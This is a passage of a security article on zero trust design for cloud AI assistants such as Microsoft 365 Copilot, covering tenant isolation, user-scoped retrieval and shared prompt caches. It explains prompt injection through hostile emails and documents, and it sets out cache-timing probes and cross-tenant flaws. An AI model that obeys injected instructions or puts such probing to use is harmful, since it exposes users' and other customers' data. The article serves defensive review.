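# Zero Trust architecture for cloud-hosted AI assistants: tenant isolation, identity-scoped data access and sandboxed code interpreters

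## What a cloud AI assistant consists of and what zero trust requires of it

A cloud AI assistant answers questions and does office work using a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The assistant runs on its provider's servers, which many organisations share. Examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Both can read a customer's files and mail to answer its staff's questions, and both can write and run small programs, for instance to total the columns of a spreadsheet.

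A tenant is one customer's share of a cloud service, with its own users, data and settings. A cloud-hosted AI assistant needs three security boundaries. Tenant isolation must prevent any tenant from reaching another's data. The assistant may read only what the person asking may read. Code that the model writes must run in a sandbox, a restricted environment separate from other systems. Many organisations now apply zero trust to all three boundaries. This security approach does not grant access based on network location, and it checks every request for identity, context and need.

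The examples and calculations that follow use an invented hospital group. Its 8,000 staff all use Copilot, and it keeps 2 million files in Microsoft 365, including rotas, letters to patients, board papers and salary lists. That is an average of 250 files per member of staff, though access in any real organisation is far from even.

### One request, from sign-in to stored history

Suppose that a ward manager in the hospital group opens Word and asks Copilot to summarise last month's complaints from patients.

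The manager first has to sign in. Microsoft Entra ID, the directory in which the group keeps an account (a directory identity) for every user and program, checks the password and, if the administrators have switched it on, a second proof such as a code on a phone. It also applies the group's Conditional Access policies, which can, for example, block a laptop with outdated security settings. Entra ID then issues an access token, a signed, time-limited credential that records who is asking and what they may do. Copilot honours both Conditional Access and the second proof, according to Microsoft's description of its architecture, but the customer has to configure them. Tenants on Microsoft's "security defaults" have the second proof switched on. Others may not, and there an attacker with a stolen password can use Copilot to search everything the victim can open.

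Copilot then prepares the prompt by searching for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to a tenant's mail, files and chats, and adding what it finds to the manager's question. Microsoft calls this grounding. Copilot can use only material that the manager may open. It has a delegated permission, which lets a program act for a signed-in user within that user's limits. Under an application permission, a program instead acts as itself, and no user's limits apply.

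Microsoft promises that access is "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions", but its architecture description does not name the token that the Copilot service presents to Graph, so customers should ask. If the service held an application permission and filtered the results afterwards, staff would normally see the same answers, but one fault in the filter could expose all 2 million files to a single prompt. With a delegated token, Graph itself rejects requests for files the user cannot open, so a fault in Copilot's own code exposes at most what the ward manager could already open.

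Next, Copilot sends the question and the retrieved passages to the LLM. In this flow the model only receives and returns text, so it needs no credential for the tenant's data. Microsoft's diagram, reproduced in XTIUM's *How Does Copilot Work*, puts the model in an Azure OpenAI subscription "for Microsoft 365". That suggests that Microsoft, not the customer, holds the subscription and runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud. Microsoft routes these calls to the closest data centres in the region, but can also send them to other regions. Encryption protects the passages in transit, but the model has to work on readable text, so the customer also has to trust whoever operates the model's servers.

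The answer goes back to Word, and Copilot stores the exchange in the manager's chat history, which the manager can reread or delete. Other copies may remain after that. Microsoft can keep audit records of prompts, responses and referenced content under retention rules the customer sets in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. Files users upload go into a Copilot folder in their OneDrive. The complaints the manager summarised may therefore end up in several places besides the original file.

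### Outside models and optional steps

Copilot now uses Anthropic's Claude models as well as OpenAI's. Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor on 7 January 2026, so it handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Topedia's *Reminder* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, reports that Microsoft's data protection addendum and product terms now apply, whereas an earlier opt-in had put customers under Anthropic's own commercial terms. Microsoft excludes the Anthropic models from its EU Data Boundary, the commitment to process European customers' data in Europe, and does not offer them in government clouds.

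Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the default settings for Anthropic models in Europe. Under the general subprocessor switch, the models are off in the EU and the UK until an administrator turns them on. A separate switch covers Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft lists this switch as on by default for tenants created after 25 March 2026 in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries. But in its notice about editing Word documents, for a rollout in May 2026, Microsoft lists the default as off in those regions and on everywhere else. A European hospital group would therefore have to check both switches in its own settings.

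If the customer enables web search, some data leaves the Microsoft 365 service boundary, within which Microsoft undertakes to keep tenants' data. According to Microsoft, Copilot Chat, a version of Copilot that does not search the organisation's files, shortens the prompt to a few words and sends them to Bing without any user or tenant identifier. If the prompt names a patient, however, those words may name the patient too.

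A code interpreter lets an assistant run code that the model writes. A separate component runs the script in a sandbox and returns the output to the model as text. Microsoft's architecture description omits this step, so it does not specify whose credentials the sandbox holds or whether tenants share a machine. The sandbox should hold no credentials. A script that totals a spreadsheet, for example, needs the spreadsheet but not a token that opens a mailbox. How well the sandbox contains a hostile script depends on the type of sandbox.

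Connectors link the assistant to other data sources, such as a hospital's incident-reporting system. A live connector queries the source on demand and can use the ward manager's own credential there. A synced connector copies the source into an index beforehand, so it normally has to read everything under an application permission, and the index then has to reproduce each item's access rules. M365 Maps' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Detailed Design*, an unofficial diagram, shows Graph connectors as an optional part of Copilot and notes that additional services may store data in other geographies.

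The table shows the whole path. Its description of hardware sharing is based partly on M365 Maps' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Architecture* (2025), another unofficial diagram, which shows customers sharing computing power and storage while each customer's data has its own encryption keys and identifiers. The rows on the code interpreter and connectors describe how such tools are usually designed and what a customer should ask about them.

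| Step | Component that acts | Credential | Do other tenants share it? | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Entra ID, with the customer's Conditional Access policies | The user's password and second proof; Entra ID issues an access token | Yes | Microsoft; the customer sets the policies |
| Prompt | Copilot, inside an office program | The signed-in user's | Yes | Microsoft |
| Retrieval | Copilot, through Microsoft Graph | The user's permissions set the limit; ask which token the service presents | Yes, with separate data for each tenant | Microsoft |
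| Call to the model | LLM | None for the tenant's files | Yes | Microsoft, or Anthropic as its subprocessor |
| Answer | Copilot | The signed-in user's | Yes | Microsoft |
| Stored history | Microsoft 365 storage and Purview | The user's; compliance staff have their own | Yes, with separate keys and identifiers | Microsoft |
| Web search (optional) | Bing | None that identifies the user or tenant | Yes | Microsoft, outside the service boundary |
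| Code interpreter (optional) | Sandbox that runs the model's code | Should be none; ask the vendor | Depends on the sandbox | Microsoft |
| Connector (optional) | Link to an outside source | The user's if live; usually a program's own if synced | Depends on the source | Microsoft and the source's operator |

Nearly every row has a "yes" in the fourth column. Software separates the tenants. Microsoft attributes the isolation of each tenant's content to Entra authorisation and role-based access control.

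### What zero trust asks for

Under the older model of security, an organisation guarded the edge of its network and trusted most of what was inside. An attacker who got past the edge could then move around with little resistance. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, start from the opposite assumption, that the attacker is already inside. Their text is Special Publication 800-207 of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Shortened, and with their bearing on an AI assistant, its seven tenets are these:

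1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. For Copilot this takes in the chat history, the connector's index and the sandbox as well as the files.
2. The organisation secures all communication, whatever its network location. A request from inside Microsoft's own data centre earns no extra trust.
3. The organisation grants access to individual resources session by session, with the least privilege that the task needs.
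4. A dynamic policy governs access. It takes account of the state of the user, the program and the device, and possibly of behaviour and surroundings.
5. The organisation monitors the security of all the equipment it owns or uses. A Copilot customer does not run the servers, so for most of them it depends on Microsoft's reports.
6. Systems authenticate and authorise strictly before they allow access, and repeat the check as circumstances change.
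7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its equipment, network and communications, and uses it to improve its security.

NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft practice guide, gives examples of what a system should check when it receives a request: the requester's identity and role, the health of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location, and whether the user is behaving consistently.

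Copilot's documented design fits the second tenet well. Microsoft states that operating inside the service boundary "doesn't grant Copilot tenant-wide visibility". The design fits the third tenet less well, because Copilot works within the user's permissions, which are usually much wider than any one task requires. When the ward manager asks for a summary of complaints, the assistant can reach every rota, letter and budget file that the manager can open. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* quotes an objection from Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, who said in October 2026, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles." FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* makes a similar case, with the example of an agent that summarises documents in one repository and may need read access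 to a single dataset.

The user's permissions are a reasonable ceiling for a search assistant's access. People use such an assistant because they do not know where the answer is, and nobody can list in advance the files that an open question will need. This limit is a much weaker safeguard once the assistant can also send mail or change records, because it can then use its surplus access to do damage as well as to find information.

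### Who decides and who enforces

Rose and colleagues divide access control between two parts. The policy decision point determines whether a requester gets access. Its policy engine weighs the request against the rules, and its policy administrator carries out the decision by issuing or cancelling the session credential. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource, where it opens, monitors and ends the connection. Behind it is what they call an implicit trust zone, in which everything is trusted to the level established at the last check, and a good design keeps this zone small.

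In Copilot, Entra ID with its Conditional Access policies is the decision point for sign-in, and the permissions on each file and mailbox determine what can be retrieved. Microsoft Graph and the storage services behind it enforce these permissions by refusing files the user may not open. The optional steps need their own enforcement points. For the code interpreter, this is the filter on the sandbox's network connections. For connectors and other tools, it is the program that receives the model's proposed call and either runs or refuses it.

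The LLM sits behind all of these, in the implicit trust zone. Once Graph returns the passages, no checkpoint separates a line the ward manager typed from a line in a stranger's email.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in content that the assistant will read, such as an email, a shared document or a web page, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. This is possible because an LLM receives the provider's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one continuous run of text, and any label separating them is only more text. The attack requires no mistake by the user, who may not notice it. Permission checks do not stop it, because the assistant reads the hostile email on behalf of someone entitled to read it, but they do limit the attacker to what the victim can reach. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of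 software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top threat to AI applications. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) points out that the threat exists even at the simplest stage of deployment, before an assistant has any tools.

### Why the model cannot be the gate

Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, recommend that the system limit each query to the user's permissions at retrieval and filter the results before they reach the model. In their guidance, summarised by Help Net Security, they say that "the model is never the control" and reject relying on instructions that tell it to show each user only what that user is cleared to see.

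The first problem with using the model as a gatekeeper is that an enforcement point has to be in front of the resource. By the time an LLM decides whether to reveal a salary list, the list is already in its input, so access has happened and the model can only control disclosure.

An LLM also cannot check a credential. Graph can verify the signature on an access token, which no one can forge without the signing key. The model receives only a sentence saying that the user is the finance director, and anyone who can add text to its input can write that sentence.

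A model acting as the only guard will also make errors. Suppose that each of the hospital group's 8,000 staff sends ten prompts a day, and that the model wrongly discloses something in one prompt out of 10,000. Even this low error rate produces 80,000 ÷ 10,000 = 8 wrongful disclosures every day. An attacker can improve the odds by retrying. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

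Newer models resist hidden instructions better than older ones, and a more resistant model is worth having as an extra layer because it reduces the number of attacks that reach the other controls. Ordinary access rules also fail, usually because somebody has shared a folder too widely. But a wrong access rule produces the same wrong result every time, so an administrator can find it with a test and correct it, whereas a model that errs once in 10,000 prompts will pass most tests.

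Rittenhouse and Johnson therefore put the control at the tool call and don't restrict what the model can propose. A policy engine evaluates each call, refuses any that no rule allows, and sends high-impact actions to a person. They name two existing products that can do this, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. In NIST's vocabulary these are decision points, and the program that blocks a refused call is the enforcement point.

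### What NIST has left open

NIST has begun to work out how its identity standards apply to AI agents, meaning systems that take actions with limited human supervision. So far it has published more questions than answers. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a demonstration project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the NIST centre that builds worked examples with commercial products. Their concept paper came out in February 2026 and invited comments until 2 April. Among the questions it put to industry were these:

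- Should an agent's identity be fixed, or last only as long as a task? Should it be tied to particular hardware or software?
- What counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how should an organisation issue, update and revoke its keys?
- How can anyone set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment?
- How should delegation work when an agent acts on behalf of a person, and how can an organisation tie the agent's identity to that person's?
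- When an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?
- How can agents log their actions and intent in a way that is tamper-proof?
- Which controls prevent prompt injection, and which limit the harm once it has happened?

The question about combined data is difficult because an assistant can infer private information from files that reveal nothing private individually. In the hospital group, a clerk might have legitimate access to the staff rota, the list of parking permits and the opening hours of an occupational health clinic. An assistant that combines them could show which nurse has been going to the clinic every Thursday, and the file permissions would not prevent this.

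Booth and colleagues put retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of fetching documents and adding them to a prompt, outside the project's scope. Copilot's basic process for answering a prompt uses this technique, so NIST's work will apply mainly to the tools, connectors and custom agents that customers attach.

The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. In August 2026 NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on those responses, warned against sharing personal credentials with agents, issuing keys that never expire and granting broad access, all habits that security staff have fought for decades. It also warned against asking people for approval so often that they click "allow" without reading. In September NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. That month the NCCoE outlined a plan to demonstrate agent identity in a software development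 setting, FedScoop reports.

The most substantial step came on 27 October, when *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent gets its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent's permissions are kept separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and the system records its actions in a log it cannot alter. NIST takes the same position as Rittenhouse and Johnson on the model as gatekeeper: "guardrails alone are insufficient", and access decisions should be deterministic, so that the same facts always produce the same decision.

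NIST published another report in November, on a workshop about handling AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants found that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection altogether. Because of an executive order of September 2026, NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI", which matters when searching for these documents.

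NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten principles. It intends to publish a practice guide with example builds, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk on 10 November, still described the project as "planned". A hospital group that buys an assistant today has no NIST-tested build to compare it with and has to apply the 2020 tenets to each component itself.

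## Checking that one customer's data is kept apart from another's

The hospital group's files sit on the same Microsoft servers as those of banks, schools and other hospitals, and software keeps them apart through logical isolation. Every file, mailbox and request carries a tenant identifier, and a service compares the request's identifier with the data's before returning anything. The alternative is to give the customer a dedicated database, search service or machine, which other customers' requests should never reach.

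Microsoft's *Design patterns for multitenant SaaS applications and Azure AI Search*, a guide for companies that build search into their own products, describes different degrees of tenant separation. A developer can give each tenant its own search service, which offers the most separation. Tenants can also share a service but have separate indexes, or share one index in which every document carries a tenant identifier and the application filters results by it.

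These designs differ in how easily a programming mistake exposes other customers' data, and in how much it exposes. In a shared index, a query sent without its tenant filter returns matching documents from every tenant, so the ward manager's search for complaints could return another hospital's. With an index per tenant, the program would have to name the wrong index, and would then expose only one other customer's data. With a service per tenant, the program would normally need both the wrong address and a credential that works there.

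Most office assistants rely on logical isolation because sharing infrastructure is cheaper. This can work well, but the tenant check has to work separately in the directory, storage, the search index and every cache.

### What Microsoft promises

Microsoft claims that Entra authorisation, role-based access control (rights granted according to a person's role) and its other safeguards together provide "threat protection and mitigation equivalent to that provided by physical isolation alone". It gives no measurements with this claim. It mentions audits, penetration tests and access reviews, but does not report what they found.

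Microsoft is also inconsistent about how much tenants share. In the same training material, it says that each tenant gets "its own isolated portion" of the infrastructure under Exchange Online (mail) and SharePoint Online (files). In more detailed documentation, it says that each Exchange mailbox database contains mailboxes from multiple tenants, and that SharePoint's search crawler reads whole databases, so a single request usually covers several tenants' sites. A reviewer should go by the more detailed documentation.

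For Copilot itself, Microsoft says that authentication and authorisation "segregate requests to the shared model among tenants". This statement leaves open whether tenants share the cache behind the model, which credentials Microsoft's own services use with one another, and which of those credentials work across tenants. The most serious flaw on record involved service credentials that worked across tenants.

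### Directory and tokens

According to Microsoft, Entra ID checks "every directory data access request" to confirm that the user or program is enabled for access to the tenant, that it is enabled for access to data there, and that its role allows this type of access. If one interface skips the tenant check, an outsider can pose as a user of another organisation, and storage, search and Copilot will all accept the outsider as that user.

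In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that Azure AD Graph, an old directory interface that Microsoft Graph has succeeded, accepted credentials called Actor tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Microsoft's services used these undocumented tokens to act for users when dealing with each other. The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, let a token from Mollema's own test tenant work as any user in any other tenant, including a Global Admin, the administrator with full control. Mollema describes it in *One Token to rule them all* (2025).

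An intruder posing as an ordinary user could have read staff details, group memberships, security policies and the recovery keys of encrypted laptops. One posing as a Global Admin could have taken over the tenant, including its mail and files. At the hospital group, that intruder could have reached all 2 million files despite Copilot's limits, by creating an account entitled to everything. Conditional Access did not apply to Actor tokens, so no customer setting would have blocked the attack.

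Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had a fix in production worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August it added restrictions on who could obtain such tokens for the old interface, and on 4 September it issued the CVE. The notice, quoted by SecurityWeek, told customers that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". The Cloud Security Alliance lists severity scores of 10.0 and 9.0 out of 10, depending on the source. Mollema tested only tenants that were open to such tests. None were in Microsoft's separate national clouds, and Mollema thinks an attack on those from the public cloud is unlikely.

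The three-day repair was fast, but the evidence about what happened before it is weak. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal telemetry. Customers cannot confirm this because reading data through the old interface left no log in the victim's tenant. Changes usually left audit entries, though these looked like the work of a real administrator. Mollema published a search that finds the unusual combination of names in those entries. Microsoft had written in July about removing such legacy practices, but Mollema notes that it did not disclose how many services still used these tokens.

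### Storage and encryption keys

A missing check in storage exposes the file or mailbox itself. SharePoint gives each tenant a permanent identifier and attaches it to every site the tenant owns. Before a database query runs, SharePoint checks the site against that identifier. It also monitors for web requests that touch more than one tenant's data, which an ordinary user's request should never do. Microsoft exempts service requests, such as the search crawler's, from this monitoring, so keeping crawled data separate depends on the crawler sorting it correctly by tenant.

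Encryption protects mainly against someone who gets hold of a disk or raw storage, though vendors often present it as a further barrier between tenants. SharePoint encrypts each stored piece of a file with its own key and keeps the keys in its content database, where the authorisation layer controls access to them. A request that gets past authorisation therefore gets the decrypted file. Entra ID uses a separate key for each partition's secrets, but a partition, such as the one for the European Union, contains many tenants.

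Customers can pay for Microsoft's Customer Key, which adds a layer of encryption to content in Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams and gives them more control. It does not make up for a missing tenant check, because the service still has to decrypt a file for any request it accepts as valid.

### Search index and connectors

An index holds extracts from documents, so a fault there can reveal their contents or titles even when the files themselves remain inaccessible. Microsoft says that every Copilot customer has a tenant-level index, which suggests that each tenant has its own index rather than filtered access to a shared one.

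In May 2020, some Office 365 users who searched their own organisation's files saw results from another organisation, according to The Register's *Microsoft gives Office 365 admins the heads-up* (2020). The files would not open, because storage still checked the request, but titles and web addresses were visible. A title alone could reveal sensitive information, such as planned redundancies on surgical wards. Microsoft sent the affected administrators a script that listed what outsiders had seen, but did not explain the cause.

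An assistant can make such a fault easier to find by accident, because the user only has to ask. In January 2025 a customer of the accounting firm Sage asked its assistant, Sage Copilot, for recent invoices and got data from other customers' accounts, according to a source quoted in Landymore's *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records*. Sage took the assistant offline for several hours and fixed it. The company said the assistant had shown "unrelated business information" to a very small number of customers, and denied that it had exposed any invoices.

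Platforms on which companies build their own assistants have the same problem. SC Media's *4 vulnerabilities in Dify expose cross-tenant data* (June 2026) describes four flaws in Dify, an open-source platform that runs more than a million applications. Three could be exploited across tenants. One let outsiders collect the messages and answers of any application they could reach, and another let any console user preview any document. Version 1.14.2 fixes the flaws, but organisations that run their own copy have to install it themselves.

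When an assistant connects to an outside company's service, keeping customers' data apart also depends on that company's tenant check. On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, released a server that let AI assistants read its customers' data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking assistants to tools. The server had a bug, apparently from the start, that could show one organisation's data to users in another. According to UpGuard (2025), which drew on Asana's notices, Asana discovered the bug on 4 June, 34 days after the release, took the server offline the same day and corrected the code.

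On 16 June, Asana wrote to every customer with a user of the MCP server. It said that it had not been hacked, and that the exposure was limited to projects, teams, tasks and similar objects that the MCP user had permission to access. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* points out that these could still include discussions and uploaded files. Asana asked customers to delete any data they had received that was not theirs, and offered logs to those who wanted to check whether others might have read their data.

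A customer whose assistant used this connector could have lost data even if isolation at Microsoft or OpenAI was faultless. The hospital group therefore has to repeat the review for each connector it switches on.

### Conversation cache

Services keep recently used data in a cache, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying the main database each time. If the cache returns another customer's data, the database's checks cannot prevent the leak, because the database is never queried.

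On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users data belonging to others. OpenAI traced the leak to a bug in an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, a widely used cache. The servers reused a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next, unrelated request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover reply was the type of data the next request expected, the server accepted it and showed it to the wrong user.

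OpenAI had made a change at 1 a.m. Pacific time that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. Some users saw the titles of another person's chats, and possibly the first message of that person's new chat. Other people may also have seen the name, email and payment address, card type and expiry date, and last four card digits of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, patched the library with its maintainers and notified the affected users. It also added a check that data returned from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

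That last check is the most useful one to ask a vendor about, because it adds little overhead and catches a mix-up whatever the cause. Before that day, the fault occurred only through a rare accident of timing, so a customer's test would almost certainly have missed it.

### Model-serving cache

The servers that run the LLM also have a cache. A model processes a prompt from left to right as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for each one. If a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the server can reuse the stored results for that part. This reuse, called prompt caching, saves money and makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner.

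If all customers share one prompt cache, someone who sends a long text for the first time and gets an unusually quick reply can infer that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. A person with a leaked board paper could use this to test whether anyone had just given it to the model. The reply contains none of the other customer's text, and the sender learns only whether a text they already have is in the cache.

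Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this signal to test the APIs of 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from a victim account. From an attacker account, they then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, asked for only one token in reply, and recorded the response time. For comparison, they also timed new random prompts that could not already be cached. Using random letters made accidental matches very unlikely, since the chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 tokens is below 1 in 10^25.

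They collected 250 response times of each kind and compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They counted caching as detected only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. By the usual large-sample formula, p ≈ exp(−2D² × 250 × 250 / 500), this requires a gap D of about 0.27. For example, the gap would be large enough if half of the fresh prompts and at least 77% of the attacker's prompts came back within 400 milliseconds. The researchers tested first within one account, then between users in one organisation, then between organisations, moving to the next level only if they had found caching at the previous one.

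They detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven of these used a global cache, shared by all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI and Azure used theirs for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI and Anthropic shared their chat model caches only within an organisation, as both had documented. The researchers did not test Copilot, but it runs on Azure's OpenAI service, so its customers have reason to ask what Azure changed.

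Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending global sharing or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI stopped the sharing in its embedding model.

A negative result from this test proves less than a positive one. DeepSeek had a cache and reported its use in every response, yet the researchers could not detect it from the timings. They also failed to reconstruct other people's prompts token by token, because one wrong guess ruins the attempt and the cache stores each guess.

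#### Intermediaries can undo the separation

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the exercise in November and December 2025 and found that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept separate accounts apart. The separation disappeared when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes its customers' prompts to many model providers under its own credentials, so that all its customers look like one organisation to the provider. At Groq, every probe between accounts found the other customer's prompt in the cache, and at OpenAI 4.8% did. Customers who gave OpenRouter their own provider keys were kept apart again. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey granted access.

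Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed in *KeyPooling* that the problem is common. None of the five open-source gateways they ran tied each customer to a separate provider credential by default, and with a shared credential all five exposed one customer's cache use to another. They found the same exposure on OpenRouter for 12 of 28 popular models. In one controlled trial they recovered eight successive tokens of a planted text that the attacking account had never seen, though each token had to be one of four known words. This goes further than Gu and colleagues did, but it is still far from reading a stranger's prompt.

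Sun and colleagues also report how providers now separate caches. OpenAI separates them by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, and allows each organisation at most 100 workspaces. A gateway with more than 100 customers therefore cannot give each one its own cache at Anthropic. Amazon's and Google's clouds separate caches for Anthropic's models by organisation.

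Microsoft is a similar intermediary for Copilot, passing some prompts to Anthropic, its subprocessor. Anthropic promised in *Prompt Caching (beta)* that different organisations "never share caches". That helps the hospital group only if Anthropic can distinguish it from Microsoft's other customers. If Microsoft sends every tenant's prompts under one organisation and workspace, the promise covers only the separation between Microsoft and Anthropic's other customers. Microsoft may well separate its tenants in some other way, and a reviewer should ask which identity reaches the cache.

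#### What separation costs

The simplest remedy is a separate cache for each customer, but customers can then no longer reuse the opening text they have in common, such as an assistant's long standard instructions (*Mirage*, 2026). Addagada (*Governing the KV Cache*, 2026) proposes mixing a secret value for each customer into the cache's labels, so that one customer's entries can never match another's. Addagada estimates that the operator keeps 93% of the caching benefit if the secret is applied only from the start of the private part of the prompt. Sun and colleagues modelled a similar split and put the overhead at 1.7–2.5%. Overhead that low is a poor reason for a vendor to let tenants share private text in a cache.

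### The reviewer's questions

Wiz, a cloud security company, built a framework for judging tenant isolation after researchers had found a series of cross-tenant flaws in cloud services. Its name, PEACH, stands for five things to measure:

- **Privilege:** tenants and host machines have minimal permissions.
- **Encryption:** each tenant's data has its own key, wherever it is stored.
- **Authentication:** each tenant's traffic with the service's control system uses a validated key of its own.
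- **Connectivity:** host machines cannot connect to each other unless the tenants involved approve.
- **Hygiene:** the operator clears away stray secrets, software and logs that could help an intruder.

Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* has reviewers check three things before these five: how complex the interface is, whether tenants share it, and what type of boundary separates them. An assistant scores badly on complexity because it accepts any text and may run code. The table follows that order and adds questions based on the failures above.

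| Question for the vendor | Related part of PEACH | What a customer can test |
|---|---|---|
| Which components do tenants share, at each layer from directory to model cache? | Interface and type of boundary | Nothing directly; ask for a written list |
| Does every interface, old ones included, take the tenant from a signed token and compare it with the data? | Authentication | Current interfaces, using two tenants of its own |
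| Which internal services can act across tenants, and how many still use tokens that bypass Conditional Access? | Privilege | Nothing |
| Does each tenant have its own key, and what releases it? | Encryption | Only its own settings, such as Customer Key |
| Does the service check who owns data that comes back from a cache? | Authentication | Very little, since such faults are rare and brief |
| Which customer identity reaches the model's prompt cache? | Authentication | Yes, on a programming interface; hardly at all inside Copilot |
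| Does each connector's operator make the same checks? | Authentication and privilege | Yes, with two accounts at that operator |
| Can tenants' machines reach the same internal service? | Connectivity | Partly, from inside the code interpreter |
| What do the logs hold, and could they show whose data leaked? | Hygiene | Ask for a sample |

The question about internal services is easy to overlook. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, OpenAI stopped the machines that run different accounts' code from connecting to each other directly, but they could still exchange data through a shared package service until OpenAI closed that route.

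The most useful test needs two trial tenants, both owned by the hospital group. The reviewer puts a file containing an invented phrase, say "heliotrope ledger 4471", in tenant B, then signs in to tenant A and asks the assistant about the file. The reviewer also requests the file by its direct address, then repeats both attempts through each connector. If the phrase appears in tenant A, isolation has failed. Testing other organisations' tenants requires their permission, and vendors have rules even for tests on a customer's own tenants.

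If n attempts produce no leak, the leak rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A thousand clean attempts therefore rule out only rates above 0.3%, and at the hospital group's 80,000 prompts a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 240 leaks daily. Such tests can find a missing filter that fails every time, but they would not have found the ChatGPT cache error, and asking Copilot questions would not have revealed CVE-2025-55241.

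The prompt cache is easier to test where the customer uses an API. Many providers now report how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache, so the reviewer does not need to time responses. Sun and colleagues use four requests. Account A sends a long random text, account B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends a different one. If the provider reports cached tokens for B's first request but not its last, the accounts share a cache. If it reports none for A's repeat, the test is inconclusive. In Copilot the user controls only part of the prompt and sees no token counts, so the customer has to rely on Microsoft's answer.

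When customers cannot test something themselves, they depend on the vendor to disclose problems quickly and to keep records of what happened. OpenAI published its explanation within a week and had identified which subscribers to notify. Asana took 12 days to write to its customers and could offer them logs. Microsoft issued its notice on the Entra ID flaw 52 days after Mollema reported it, and Mollema published the full account 13 days later. The hospital group can ask for a contractual notification deadline and for logs of every access to its tenant by the vendor's own services.

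## Limiting what the assistant can read to what the user may read

Tenant isolation keeps other organisations out of the hospital group's files, but it does not stop a porter from asking the assistant about a colleague's disciplinary hearing. Whether the porter gets an answer depends on the permissions under which the assistant searches and on how carefully the group has set its access rules.

### Delegated and application permissions

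The same permission can exist in both forms. Microsoft gives the example of Files.Read.All, which as a delegated permission lets a program read the files that the signed-in user can open. As an application permission, it lets the program read any file in the tenant with nobody signed in, which at the hospital group means all 2 million files.

With delegated access, a program has scopes, which are the kinds of access that a user or administrator has approved for it. The program can do only what both its scopes and the user's own rights allow, which Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* calls the "least privileged intersection".

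Suppose the ward manager can read 60,000 files, edit 300 of them and send mail. An assistant with only the delegated Files.Read.All scope can read all 60,000 files but cannot edit or send anything. If an administrator adds a scope for writing files, the assistant can also edit those 300 files.

The same scopes give a program much more access when the user has more rights. In Microsoft's example, a program with a delegated scope for updating user profiles can update every profile in the organisation when an administrator with rights over all accounts signs in. The hospital group's administrators should therefore use the assistant from an ordinary account and keep their privileged accounts for administration.

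Only an administrator can approve application permissions. Users can approve many delegated permissions for their own data, although the most powerful also need an administrator's approval. The owner of a data source can also preauthorise a program, so the program's users never see a consent prompt. A reviewer should read the grants recorded in the directory rather than rely on what staff remember approving. Microsoft Graph records delegated and application grants as separate types of object, so the reviewer has to check both. Some access is granted outside this system, for example through Exchange roles.

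### Passing the user's identity from service to service

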